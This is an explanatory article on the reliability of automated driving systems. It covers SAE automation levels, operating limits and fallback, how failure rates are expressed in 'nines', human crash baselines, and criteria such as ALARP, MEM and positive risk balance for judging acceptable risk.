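# Reliability targets for automated driving, and how well the vehicles know their own limits

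## What an automated driving system does and how its failures are counted

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving of a road vehicle without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that locates the vehicle, identifies other road users, predicts their movements and chooses a path. Much of that software consists of neural networks, which learn from recorded examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added other cities. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for such systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*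 (2026).

Judging whether a driverless vehicle is fit for the road requires deciding how often it can be allowed to fail and finding out whether it can detect when it is about to fail. Both questions require shared terms, and the first also requires a failure rate for the human drivers the vehicle would replace.

### Who is driving

Most of the vocabulary comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering body SAE International. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, which consists of watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, steering, accelerating, braking and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The taxonomy sorts features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), according to which parts of the task fall to the human and which to the machine.

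At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the human watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise work this way. At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task within its permitted conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may look away but has to take over on request. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, is one of the few examples on sale. At Level 4, the system also handles situations in which it cannot continue driving, so nobody needs to sit behind the wheel. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reports 68% fewer crashes per mile for them than for human drivers. Level 5, driving without human input under all conditions, does not exist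 yet. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS).

A level records the role that the designers assigned to the human and to the system, though people often read it as a grade of quality. A bad Level 4 system is still a Level 4 system, and a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is still, for SAE's purposes, the driver. The level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next. It also establishes who has to catch a failure, which is an attentive human at Level 2, an inattentive human at Level 3, and the machine itself at Level 4. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

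### Operating limits, fallback and remote help

No ADS on the road today drives everywhere. Each has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds, times and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. According to the law firm Sidley, which summarised the UN rules while they were still in draft, a manufacturer must describe geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet (Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). BMW's traffic-jam system has a very narrow ODD, while a city taxi's is far wider. A taxi can still leave its ODD mid-journey, for example when rain turns to snow.

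Fallback is the response when the system leaves its ODD or suffers a failure that prevents it from driving. At Level 3, a human performs the fallback. According to the SAE role table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this person is responsible for answering a request to intervene "in a timely manner", noticing certain vehicle failures, and deciding whether and how to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, usually stopped state for a vehicle that cannot or should not continue. At Level 4, the ADS must reach this condition without human help. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a vehicle confined to a city centre that malfunctions and moves itself to a safe location.

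SAE defines a separate "failure mitigation strategy" for cases where a Level 3 driver does not respond. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) describes it as an automatic controlled stop after the driver has failed for a prolonged time to retake the controls. The strategy also covers events that incapacitate the ADS itself. Terms differ slightly between bodies. A May 2026 amendment to the UN text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026), uses the term "mitigated risk condition".

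Many driverless vehicles can also call a person in a control centre. In remote assistance, that person gives advice or confirmation while the vehicle keeps driving itself. If the person steers and brakes, that is remote driving, which SAE does not class as automated driving. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, and AVSC (2023), from an industry safety consortium, limits it to guidance without direct control. So remote assistance cannot serve as a backup for preventing an imminent collision.

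Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, says in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for help might be a financial concern for a company but are not in themselves a safety problem. The danger, he says, is a vehicle that should have called for help but did not because it is "driving confused without realizing it".

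### Faults, insufficiencies and misuse

A vehicle can become dangerous because it has a fault, because a working system is not good enough for the situation, or because people misuse it. The car industry has separate standards for the first two. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a seized brake actuator, a memory chip that corrupts a value, or a coding error. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where every component works as designed but the vehicle still behaves dangerously. For example, a camera with no fault may be unable to pick out a dark coat on an unlit road.

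Misuse matters most at Level 2, where the driver must supervise the system. IIHS notes that supervising is monotonous, which makes drivers less attentive, and that some drivers trust the technology too much. Level 4 eliminates most of this problem by removing the human supervisor, but that person might have caught the system's errors.

Insufficiency is the dominant source of failure in learned driving software. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains why, drawing on the experience of getting BMW's Level 3 system approved. ISO 26262 starts from a specification that it assumes to be safe and requires engineers to resolve every error found in testing. If the specification doesn't say that the car should slow down for potholes, the standard doesn't require anyone to check what happens at one. Resolving every error is also unworkable for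 perception. For example, current perception cannot meet with certainty a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. Intensive testing will always find violations, and even after improving the system, engineers cannot be sure it will handle the next new combination of light, weather and clothing.

This difficulty is less apparent at lower levels of automation, where the human driver can correct some errors. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. Even a driver with both hands on the wheel could not correct a violent jerk of the steering, so the engineers cap the steering force, which requires no complex perception. The driver can probably correct the gentler errors that remain, so the makers might accept about one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, a rate that road tests can demonstrate. At Level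 3 and above, the driver can no longer be relied on to correct errors, so safety depends much more on every component that detects a dangerous situation or reacts to it.

Insufficiencies are also harder for the vehicle itself to detect. A dead sensor usually causes a missing signal or a failed electrical check, but a neural network that misses a cyclist still outputs a normal-looking list of objects, without the cyclist.

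Werling and colleagues argue that treating faults and insufficiencies separately, as the two standards do, duplicates work and can leave gaps in responsibility. They prefer to estimate the risk from both together. They have a stake in this method, since they are describing the approval of their own product, but their point is fair because a pedestrian is in the same danger whether the camera broke or worked but failed to recognise her.

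### Grading the harm

Most failures hurt nobody. A missed detection matters only if there was someone to detect, and a collision can do anything from denting a bumper to killing someone. Anyone reporting a failure rate therefore needs to state which event it counts. Crashes are usually graded as property damage only, any injury, serious injury or death. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, defines a crash outcome as an event at or above a severity threshold fixed in advance. A low threshold includes many trivial events, but raising it to count only the outcomes people care about most leaves very few events to analyse.

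The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, publishes crash counts for human driving. Each rate below is a 2024 crash total from its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), divided by the 3,294 billion miles vehicles traveled that year.

| Police-reported crashes, US, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 36,297 | 1.10 | 91 million |
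| Injury, not fatal | 1,676,700 | 51 | 2.0 million |
| Property damage only | 4,467,244 | 136 | 740,000 |
| All | 6,180,241 | 188 | 530,000 |

The table has no separate row for serious injuries because this overview groups all non-fatal injuries together. The counts of less severe crashes are also too low. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit that includes unreported crashes in its estimates, puts the 2024 total at about 13.1 million crashes, roughly twice the police figure. Deaths rarely go unrecorded, which is one reason so much of the argument about automated driving uses them.

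The usual baseline is 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, based on 39,345 deaths in about 3.3 trillion miles in 2024. These figures are statistical projections from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024* (2025), and Scanlon and colleagues also use them. NHTSA later counted 39,254 deaths, a rate of 1.19, but the difference is too small to affect any comparison.

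Engineers tend to state equipment failures per hour of operation, so the baseline needs converting. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour:

1.20 deaths / 100,000,000 miles × 30 miles per hour = 3.6 deaths per 10 million hours

That is one death in about 2.8 million hours, or more than 300 years of nonstop driving. The hourly rate rises in proportion to the assumed speed, so at 60 miles per hour the same rate per mile gives 7.2 deaths per 10 million hours.

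The baseline of 1.20 per 100 million vehicle miles counts deaths, and one crash can cause several. It also doesn't count a crash separately for each vehicle involved. The 36,297 fatal crashes of 2024 involved 55,620 drivers, according to NHTSA figures reproduced by the National Safety Council, which works out at about 1.69 involvements per 100 million vehicle miles. A company that counts every fatal crash involving one of its vehicles should compare itself with 1.69, not 1.20. NHTSA counts people who die within 30 days of a crash, while the National Safety Council, which follows death certificates for up to a year, counts 42,789 deaths for 2024.

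The human death rate of 1.20 also varies by state, by driver and over time. State rates in NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 run from 0.62 in Massachusetts to 1.79 in Mississippi. The average includes drunk drivers, and 30% of the deaths in 2024 occurred in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver. The national rate was 1.38 in 2021, and Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* (2026) gives NHTSA's estimate for 2025 as 1.10. A system that exactly matched the human drivers of 2024 would have had a death rate about 9% higher than that of human drivers in 2025.

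### What a machine can know about itself

Self-knowledge, for a driving system, is the ability to estimate while driving how likely it is to be wrong or to fail. The term does not imply consciousness. A car has some self-knowledge if it lowers its confidence in its object detection as fog thickens and the lowered confidence matches how often its detections are then correct. This match is called calibration.

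Such an estimate has to cover two sorts of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world or in the process being measured. Werling and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian stepping into the lane without warning, which more data will not make less likely. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. Their example is the exact diameter of the car's wheels, which the car needs to calculate its speed. The car starts with a rough estimate and refines it as it drives. A neural network has similar uncertainty about a kind of vehicle that was scarce in its training data, but it may have no chance to learn more before it has to act.

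Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty usually occur together. In a simplified example, Werling and colleagues suppose that a sensor has encountered 1,000 pedestrians and missed none. They treat any single miss as aleatoric and uncertainty about the sensor's true miss rate as epistemic. If all miss rates are considered equally likely beforehand, the expected miss rate after *k* misses in *n* encounters is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no misses, that is 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 encounters and 1 in 10,002 after 10,000. The estimate falls because the extra data reduces uncertainty about the sensor, even though the sensor hasn't changed.

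Werling and colleagues concede that the two can be hard to tell apart, but they do not think the distinction is crucial, because both feed into the same estimate of risk. That holds for engineers adding up risk before release. But Werling and colleagues' figure of 1 in 1,002 is an average over many encounters, and a vehicle approaching a particular crossing in fog needs an estimate for that crossing, where the source of the doubt matters more. If a pedestrian at the kerb might step out, the vehicle can slow down and leave room. If the object ahead resembles nothing in the training data, the network's confidence estimate is suspect, because the network learned to estimate confidence from that same data.

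## Stating reliability in nines

Engineers often shorten a very high success rate to the number of nines in it. A system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, and one that works 99.9999% of the time has six. The exact definition uses *p*, the probability of failure in one unit of use:

number of nines = −log₁₀(*p*)

A failure probability of one in a million gives exactly six nines, and one in 500,000 gives 5.7. Each extra nine means a tenfold cut in failures, so halving the failures adds only 0.3 nines. The 68% reduction in crashes that IIHS reports for Waymo's taxis amounts to about half a nine.

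The convention is familiar from computing, where a web service with three nines is down for almost nine hours a year. Downtime is a share of time, so everyone reads that percentage the same way. A crash is an event, so its probability has to be stated per unit, such as a mile, a trip, an hour or a single decision by the software. Readers can't interpret a number of nines without knowing that unit and which events count as failures.

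### The unit and the failure

Take the US baseline of 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which is a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile:

−log₁₀(1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 7.9 nines per mile

A ten-mile trip carries ten times the risk of one mile, so the same driving has 6.9 nines per trip. An hour at 30 miles per hour carries 30 times the risk, which gives 6.4. If a driving system makes a fresh decision every tenth of a second, it makes 36,000 of them in that hour, and the human death rate works out at 11 nines per decision. In general, moving to a unit *k* times as large subtracts log₁₀(*k*) from the number of nines. (Deaths per mile are not quite a probability, because one crash can kill several people, but correcting for this changes the result by only about 0.03.)

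Changing the definition of failure moves the number just as far. These are the results for American drivers in 2024:

| Failure counted | Per mile | Per ten-mile trip | Per hour at 30 mph | Per 0.1-second decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Crash with injury or death | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| Death | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 11.0 |

The same drivers on the same roads have anything from 4.2 to 11 nines.

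Popular accounts often leave the unit vague. According to Jalopnik's *Human Drivers Avoid Crashes 99.999819% Of The Time*, a self-driving car has to beat that percentage to be safer than a person. Gizmodo Australia, which ran the same article, calls it "nearly six nines". The percentage implies 1.81 crashes per million units, and it almost certainly counts police-reported crashes of every severity per vehicle mile. That is one crash in about 550,000 miles, close to the 530,000 that the 2024 counts give. If the unit were hours, as "of the time" suggests, the rate at 30 miles per hour would be one crash in almost 17 million miles, about 30 times better than police records show. Nearly three-quarters of police-reported crashes in 2024 damaged only property.

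Rounding the number of nines can also change the target substantially. Jalopnik concludes that self-driving cars will need to be 99.9999% crash-free, or six nines. Human drivers are at 5.74 nines, and rounding that up to six would require 45% fewer crashes.

Fortune (2025) says 99.9999% of flights, or six nines, land without incident, and calls for similar reliability from Tesla and Waymo. Applied to ten-mile taxi rides, this standard could be very strict or very lax, depending on what counts as an incident. One police-reported crash per million rides would be about one-nineteenth of the rate for human drivers, while one death per million rides would be about eight times the human rate.

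### Compounding, and what a demonstration proves

Small error rates add up over distance. If every mile carries the same failure probability *p*, and the miles are independent of one another, then

probability of *N* miles without a failure = (1 − *p*)^*N*

A car that is 99% reliable per mile has about a 90% chance of finishing a ten-mile trip without a failure. Over 100 miles the chance drops to 37%, and over 1,000 miles it is about one in 23,000. At 99.99% per mile, the car will almost always complete the ten-mile trip and has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 miles, but its chance of completing 10,000 miles is 37%.

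A flawless ride is therefore weak evidence of reliability. A car that fails every 15 miles on average has an even chance of completing a ten-mile demonstration without a mistake. Even a customer who has taken a thousand ten-mile rides without trouble can't tell from experience whether the car has four nines per mile or six. A four-nines car would produce that record more than a third of the time, even though it fails a hundred times as often as a six-nines car.

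Owners of driver-assistance systems often make this mistake, according to a post in *The long road to autonomous vehicle safety*, a thread on an investors' forum. They report that the software works 99% of the time and conclude that it is close to driving unsupervised. The post puts human driving at six nines per mile, or one crash in a million miles, which slightly overstates how safe human drivers are. A system with four nines fails once every 10,000 miles, so by the poster's reckoning it is 1% of the way to human safety.

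### The march of nines

Counting nines gives a much more encouraging answer, since four out of six is two-thirds of the way. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, measures progress this way. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy called it "a march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work, and a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first.

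Karpathy's history of self-driving is consistent with the arithmetic of compounding. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo took him on a drive around Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. The public could not hail a driverless taxi until years later. He attributes the gap between demonstration and product to how serious failures can be, and says the same gap exists for software whose mistakes could expose people's personal data.

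He gives no unit for his nines and doesn't define a failure. "Works 90% of the time" seems to mean that nine attempts in ten go well, in which case a needless stop or a missed turn would count as a failure, as a crash would. Patel says human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles "or every seven years", but the two figures don't match. According to an estimate in the forum thread, a typical American drives 100,000 miles in six or seven years, so 400,000 miles would take about 25 years.

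Tesla used the phrase on its earnings call of 22 July 2026. An analyst asked what would prompt the company to expand its robotaxi service faster, and offered crashes per million miles as a possible measure. Chief executive Elon Musk replied that the "march of nines" was essentially the only constraint on growth. The published versions of his answer disagree about how many nines he wants:

| Version of the call | Reliability wanted | Nines |
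|---|---|---|
| *The long road to autonomous vehicle safety* | 99.999999% | 8 |
| Dolphin Research | 99.99999% | 7 |
| Sina Finance | 99.999% | 5 |

Eight nines is the most likely count, because the forum thread appears to quote Musk word for word. Dolphin Research's *TSLA (2Q26 Trans)* (2026) condenses the call into notes. Sina Finance's *Full text* (2026) reads like a translation into Chinese and back, and it renders FSD, Tesla's driving software, as "the fire department". Still, a long string of spoken nines is easy to miscount, and the failure rates implied by the highest and lowest versions differ by a factor of 1,000.

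None of the three versions includes a unit or a definition of failure, although the analyst had offered both in the question. In his opening remarks, Musk said the company wanted to grow without harming anyone, and ideally without running over a pet, according to the transcript *Tesla Q2 FY26 Earnings Call* (2026). This hints at what he would count as a failure, but he did not connect it to the percentage.

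The omission makes the target nearly meaningless. Eight nines per mile is one failure in 100 million miles. If a failure means a death, that is only a sixth below the human rate. If it means a police-reported crash, people crash 188 times as often. If the target instead applies to each decision, and the car makes one every tenth of a second, eight nines would allow a failure about every 83,000 miles at 30 miles per hour. If those failures were crashes, the cars would crash about six times as often as human drivers.

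Tesla's record is much too short to test such a target. On the same call, the company claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). A driver with the average human rate of 1.88 police-reported crashes per million miles would have a 49% chance of covering that distance without a crash. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March (The Standard, 2026, *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*). Even over that distance, a fleet with eight nines of reliability per mile would average only about two failures.

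### What an average hides

Naming the unit and the failure makes a number of nines meaningful, but it is still an average over very different events and conditions. Differences in severity are the easiest to miss. If a fleet has half as many crashes per mile as human drivers but twice as many fatal ones, its reliability is 0.3 nines higher than theirs for all crashes and 0.3 nines lower for fatal crashes. A company that published only the first figure would appear to have made the roads safer.

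Failures also cluster. If a fleet has six nines per mile but all its failures happen on the 1% of its miles driven in heavy rain at night, it has only four nines in those conditions, or one failure every 10,000 miles. A passenger who travels mostly on such nights gets close to four-nines reliability, whatever the fleet's average. The compounding formula is also inaccurate here, because it assumes that every mile is equally risky. A long failure-free record on easy miles can have little bearing on hard ones. The Standard notes that Tesla's service in Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando kept to less-trafficked neighbourhoods outside the city centres, so a failure rate measured there might not hold downtown.

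Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas every car in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day and average one crash per million miles might have one crash every ten days. It might also go 999 days without a crash and then have 100 in one day, after a faulty update or on the first day of a new kind of road marking. The fleet has six nines in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous to release because its record is perfect until the day it fails, and a city's emergency services would have to deal with all 100 crashes at once.

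The last difficulty is that a car can gain nines by not driving. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain may hardly ever hit anything, yet strand a passenger on every tenth trip. It might then have seven nines per mile if only crashes count as failures, but one nine if every uncompleted trip does. A needless stop is usually much less harmful than a collision, though a car stopped in a fast lane is also a hazard. The two failures need separate figures, especially since making a car more cautious often reduces one and increases the other. Remote help complicates the count further. Karpathy suspects that people in remote centres are more involved in driverless services than passengers realise, though he admits that he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. When a remote worker rescues a trip, the passenger still arrives, but the software has not completed the trip on its own.

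### The effort each nine takes

Karpathy's claim that effort per nine is constant does have one advantage over most statements about nines, which is that it doesn't depend on the unit. Switching from miles to trips lowers the starting point and the goal by the same amount, so the number of nines still to gain stays the same. The claim amounts to saying that every tenfold cut in failures costs the same, or

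*p* = *p*₀ × 10^(−*E*/*c*)

where *p*₀ is the failure rate at the start, *E* is the effort spent since then and *c* is the effort per nine. The definition of failure still matters, because a team might cut needless stops tenfold far more cheaply than fatal crashes.

His evidence is his own memory of five years at Tesla, during which the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", though he says he doesn't know the exact number. The difference between two and three is a factor of ten in the failure rate. Even an exact total wouldn't be enough to test the claim, because three nines in five years could mean 20 months each, or six months for the first and three years for the last. A test would require a failure rate measured the same way, on comparable roads, over several nines, and a record of the engineering hours, computing and test driving that went into each.

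Later nines are likely to take more effort because engineers improve the system partly by finding and fixing its failures, which become harder to find as they become rarer. Collecting 100 examples takes about 100,000 miles of driving when the car fails every 1,000 miles, but 100 million miles when it fails every million. If failures fell only in inverse proportion to total effort, so that doubling the effort halved them, each new nine would require nine times all the previous effort. A computer-generated summary pasted into the forum thread also asserts that costs rise with every nine, but gives no data.

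A growing fleet could offset some of this. Musk said on the July call that Tesla's robotaxi mileage was growing by more than 10% a week, and at 10% a week it would increase tenfold in about 24 weeks. Each nine might then take a similar number of months, but the work would not be constant, because each would still require ten times more driving than the last. According to Musk, the fleet also can't grow freely until the cars reach those levels of reliability.

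Better methods could also reduce the work needed for later nines. Patel suggested that much of the early work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models now provide with almost no extra effort. Karpathy wasn't fully convinced and said these models still make plenty of mistakes and have many gaps. If Patel is even partly right, though, the effort each nine took at Tesla between 2017 and 2022 is a poor guide to the effort needed now. Karpathy's rule is a useful warning that going from 90% to 99% leaves most of the work undone, but his recollections are too limited to support a forecast of when a fleet will reach a particular target.

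## Choosing an acceptable rate of harm

Deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough takes more than a precise failure rate. It also requires an acceptance criterion, which is the maximum rate of harm, or another condition, used to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, leaves much of this choice to the manufacturer. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard permits any reasoned principle and lists four: as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), at least as good as the existing system (GAMAB), and positive risk balance. Another approach compares the vehicle with a model of a competent and careful driver.

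### Rules from older industries

ALARP, MEM and GAMAB appear in EN 50126, a European railway safety standard. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) applies them to automated cars on German motorways.

ALARP comes from British safety law. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and below a lower limit, no one has to reduce it. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is out of proportion to the benefit. EN 50126 gives no numbers for the limits, so Junietz and colleagues take theirs from an engineering consultancy. The upper limit is 1 death in 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk of dying on the road, and the lower is 1 in 10 million, roughly the risk from lightning.

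Most of the disagreement is about cases between the limits. Suppose an extra sensor costs $500 per vehicle. If it prevents one death for every 10,000 equipped vehicles, each life saved costs $5 million, and a manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving the sensor out. If it prevents one death per million equipped vehicles, each life saved costs $500 million, and the manufacturer could reasonably leave it out.

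A vehicle can therefore be safer than human drivers and still fail ALARP. Simon Burton, then a safety director at Bosch, argues in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) that matching the accident statistics may not be enough if good engineering practice could produce a system much better than the average driver. ALARP's drawback is that it gives no target at the start of a project, because the answer depends on what each improvement turns out to cost.

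MEM does give a number. It starts from the age at which people are least likely to die, which is about ten. EN 50126 lets any single technical system add at most one-twentieth of the yearly death risk at that age, since people use several such systems. With recent German mortality figures, the limit is

1/20 × 5 deaths per 100,000 people per year = 2.5 deaths per million people per year

This caps a person's risk over a year, so the permitted hourly rate depends on how much they travel. Someone who rides for 400 hours a year could accept one death per 160 million hours, which is nearly 60 times stricter than the US rate for human driving of one per 2.8 million hours. Someone who rides for 40 hours a year could accept ten times as much risk per hour. The link to childhood mortality is also rather arbitrary. Fewer children die now than in the 1980s, when the standard's figures were collected,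 so the limit has fallen to about a quarter of its old value.

GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to carry no more risk than the one it replaces. The figures in Junietz and colleagues imply about 1.5 deaths per billion kilometres of manual driving on German motorways. The US average for all roads is about 7.5, so the permitted risk depends heavily on which driving the system replaces. Burton questions whether GAMAB applies at all, since one could argue that automated driving is a fundamentally new technology and not a replacement for the human driver.

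### Positive risk balance

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry wrote that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which it called a positive balance of risks. The commission's next rule accepts technically unavoidable risks as long as the balance is positive. Koopman and Widen (2024) say in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the German car industry in particular has treated a positive balance of risks as its guiding principle ever since.

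The rule is close to GAMAB, but it requires an improvement and names human driving as the comparison. A system may do slightly worse than people in some situations if it does better overall. Werling and colleagues write BMW's version as

*k* × (system's injury rate per hour) < (human injury rate per hour)

where *k* is a safety factor greater than 1. The condition has to hold separately for all injuries, for severe or fatal ones and for deaths, so a company can't offset extra deaths with fewer bruises. In their invented example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. With *k* = 2, the system would have to cause fewer than 75.

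Two choices can greatly change the result of this formula. The first is which collisions to count, because Werling and colleagues leave out those that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The second is which driving to take the human rate from, since it has to be comparable to the system's. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and the EU's rules for automated vehicles both use human performance as the baseline. Only the EU rules link that baseline to the system's own ODD. Without this link, a motorway system could be safer than the average human driver across all roads but much more dangerous than human drivers on motorways.

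### Modelling a careful driver

The average for human driving includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Excluding deaths involving alcohol-impaired drivers, while keeping mileage the same, would lower the 2024 US death rate from 1.20 to 0.84 per 100 million miles. Some people think a machine should have to match a good driver rather than the average one. Engineers can test this directly by simulating how a competent, careful driver would handle a dangerous situation and checking whether the automated system does at least as well.

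The guidance attached to UN Regulation 157 contains such a model. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in from the next lane. The reference driver begins to react once that vehicle has strayed more than 0.375 metres from its usual position in the lane. Recognising the risk takes 0.4 seconds, starting to brake takes another 0.75, and reaching full braking of 0.774 *g* takes 0.6 more. The driver never steers.

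Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other vehicle at 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by about 6.4 metres before the reference driver touches the brakes and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. This driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap is more than about 10 metres when the reaction begins. An automated system that hits a vehicle cutting in 15 metres ahead fails the comparison. If the vehicle cuts in 5 metres ahead, a collision isn't a failure, because the reference driver would have crashed too.

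Waymo's model is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Its reaction time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that another road user isn't behaving as expected, so it responds faster to a car that swerves suddenly than to one that drifts. No real driver is always this attentive, so NIEON is a stricter standard than average driving. In 2022 Waymo's researchers tested the model in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, with the simulated driver responding to another road user's error. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The set of crashes was small, and Waymo had built both the software and the model it was compared with.

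Careful-driver models are good at identifying crashes that a vehicle should have avoided, but they don't limit how often it encounters conflicts. A vehicle that handles each conflict as well as the model, but encounters twice as many as a careful person, would pass every comparison and still have twice as many crashes. The models also cover only the situations that somebody has simulated. They work better alongside a limit on the overall crash rate than in place of one.

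### What a rate means for a fleet

Rates per hour are hard to picture until they are multiplied by the size of a fleet. Ten million vehicles that each drive 400 hours a year cover 4 billion hours:

| Standard | Hours per death | Deaths per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver at 30 mph | 2.8 million | 1,440 |
| ALARP upper limit | 4 million | 1,000 |
| One death per ten million hours | 10 million | 400 |
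| MEM | 160 million | 25 |
| One death per billion hours | 1 billion | 4 |
| ALARP lower limit | 4 billion | 1 |

The ALARP and MEM rows are based on one user per vehicle and include only users' deaths, while the figure for human drivers includes all deaths. If the average US driver were the reference, GAMAB would permit up to 1,440 deaths, and positive risk balance would permit any number below that.

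At one death per ten million hours, the fleet would kill about 1,000 fewer people a year than human drivers do, but its makers would still have to explain more than one death a day.

*What is an acceptable risk?*, the German research organisation Fraunhofer's preview of a 2025 conference talk, argues that the established rules tolerate far more incidents than mature safety-critical car systems have in the field. Its example assumes a rate of one death per billion hours and a fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each use a driver-assistance system for 1,000 hours over their lifetimes. That is 100 million hours in total, so the expected number of deaths is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is about 10%. With ten million vehicles, the expected number is 10 and at least one death is almost certain.

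The talk's alternative is "effectively no fleet incidents", which requires a rate so low that nobody expects a critical event during the product's lifetime. Betschinske and colleagues credit the idea to Stellet, Ebel and Müller (2023). If we assume, for illustration, that "nobody expects" means a 1% chance, the smaller fleet could have at most one event per 10 billion hours, and the larger fleet at most one per trillion hours.

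The events are violations of safety goals, such as never braking hard without cause, not deaths. ISO 26262 grades these goals from A to D, with D the most critical. In the simplest version of the proposal, a violation of a D goal counts as one event and each lower grade counts a tenth as much as the one above it, so 100 violations of a B goal equal one of a D goal. Fraunhofer would often prefer finer weights based on expert judgement, but concedes that the method may be unusable where experts have no reasonable basis for choosing them.

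The proposal suits a narrow function such as emergency braking, where manufacturers already come close to meeting it. It is harder to apply to a fully self-driving car in a city, because nobody could demonstrate rates this low by test driving. The standard also depends on how many vehicles a company sells. If a company sold 1,000 cars, each could fail 100 times as often as a car from a company that sold 100,000, even though a pedestrian in front of it would be in far more danger.

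### Who bears the risk

Users choose an automated vehicle and benefit from it, but most of the people around it do neither. Studies of risk acceptance, many from the debates over nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, found that people tolerate much more risk when they choose it. Junietz and colleagues put the accepted yearly risk of death at up to 1 in 100 for voluntary activities, 1 in 100,000 at work and 1 in a million for involuntary risks. They divide the older workplace and involuntary figures by four to reflect today's lower mortality.

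For users, Junietz and colleagues add the MEM allowance to the existing motorway risk, which gives 2.15 deaths per billion kilometres. That is about 40% higher than the rate for human drivers, so a system at this limit would fail the positive risk balance test. They argue that the extra risk is acceptable because users get something in return.

Other road users get a stricter limit of 2.5 deaths per 10 million people per year from the new technology. As automated vehicles become more common, people meet them more often, so each vehicle has to be safer:

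permitted deaths per billion kilometres = 0.0625 / (automated share of traffic)

This limit permits 6.25 deaths per billion kilometres at a 1% share and 0.625 at a 10% share. It becomes stricter than the users' limit at a share of about 3%, or around 1.6 million vehicles in Germany.

For society as a whole, Junietz and colleagues would let fatal crashes rise slightly above their downward trend at first, by about 23 a year on German motorways. By the time all cars are automated, the rate would have to be well below the trend. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* applies the same approach to cities and groups other road users by how they travel.

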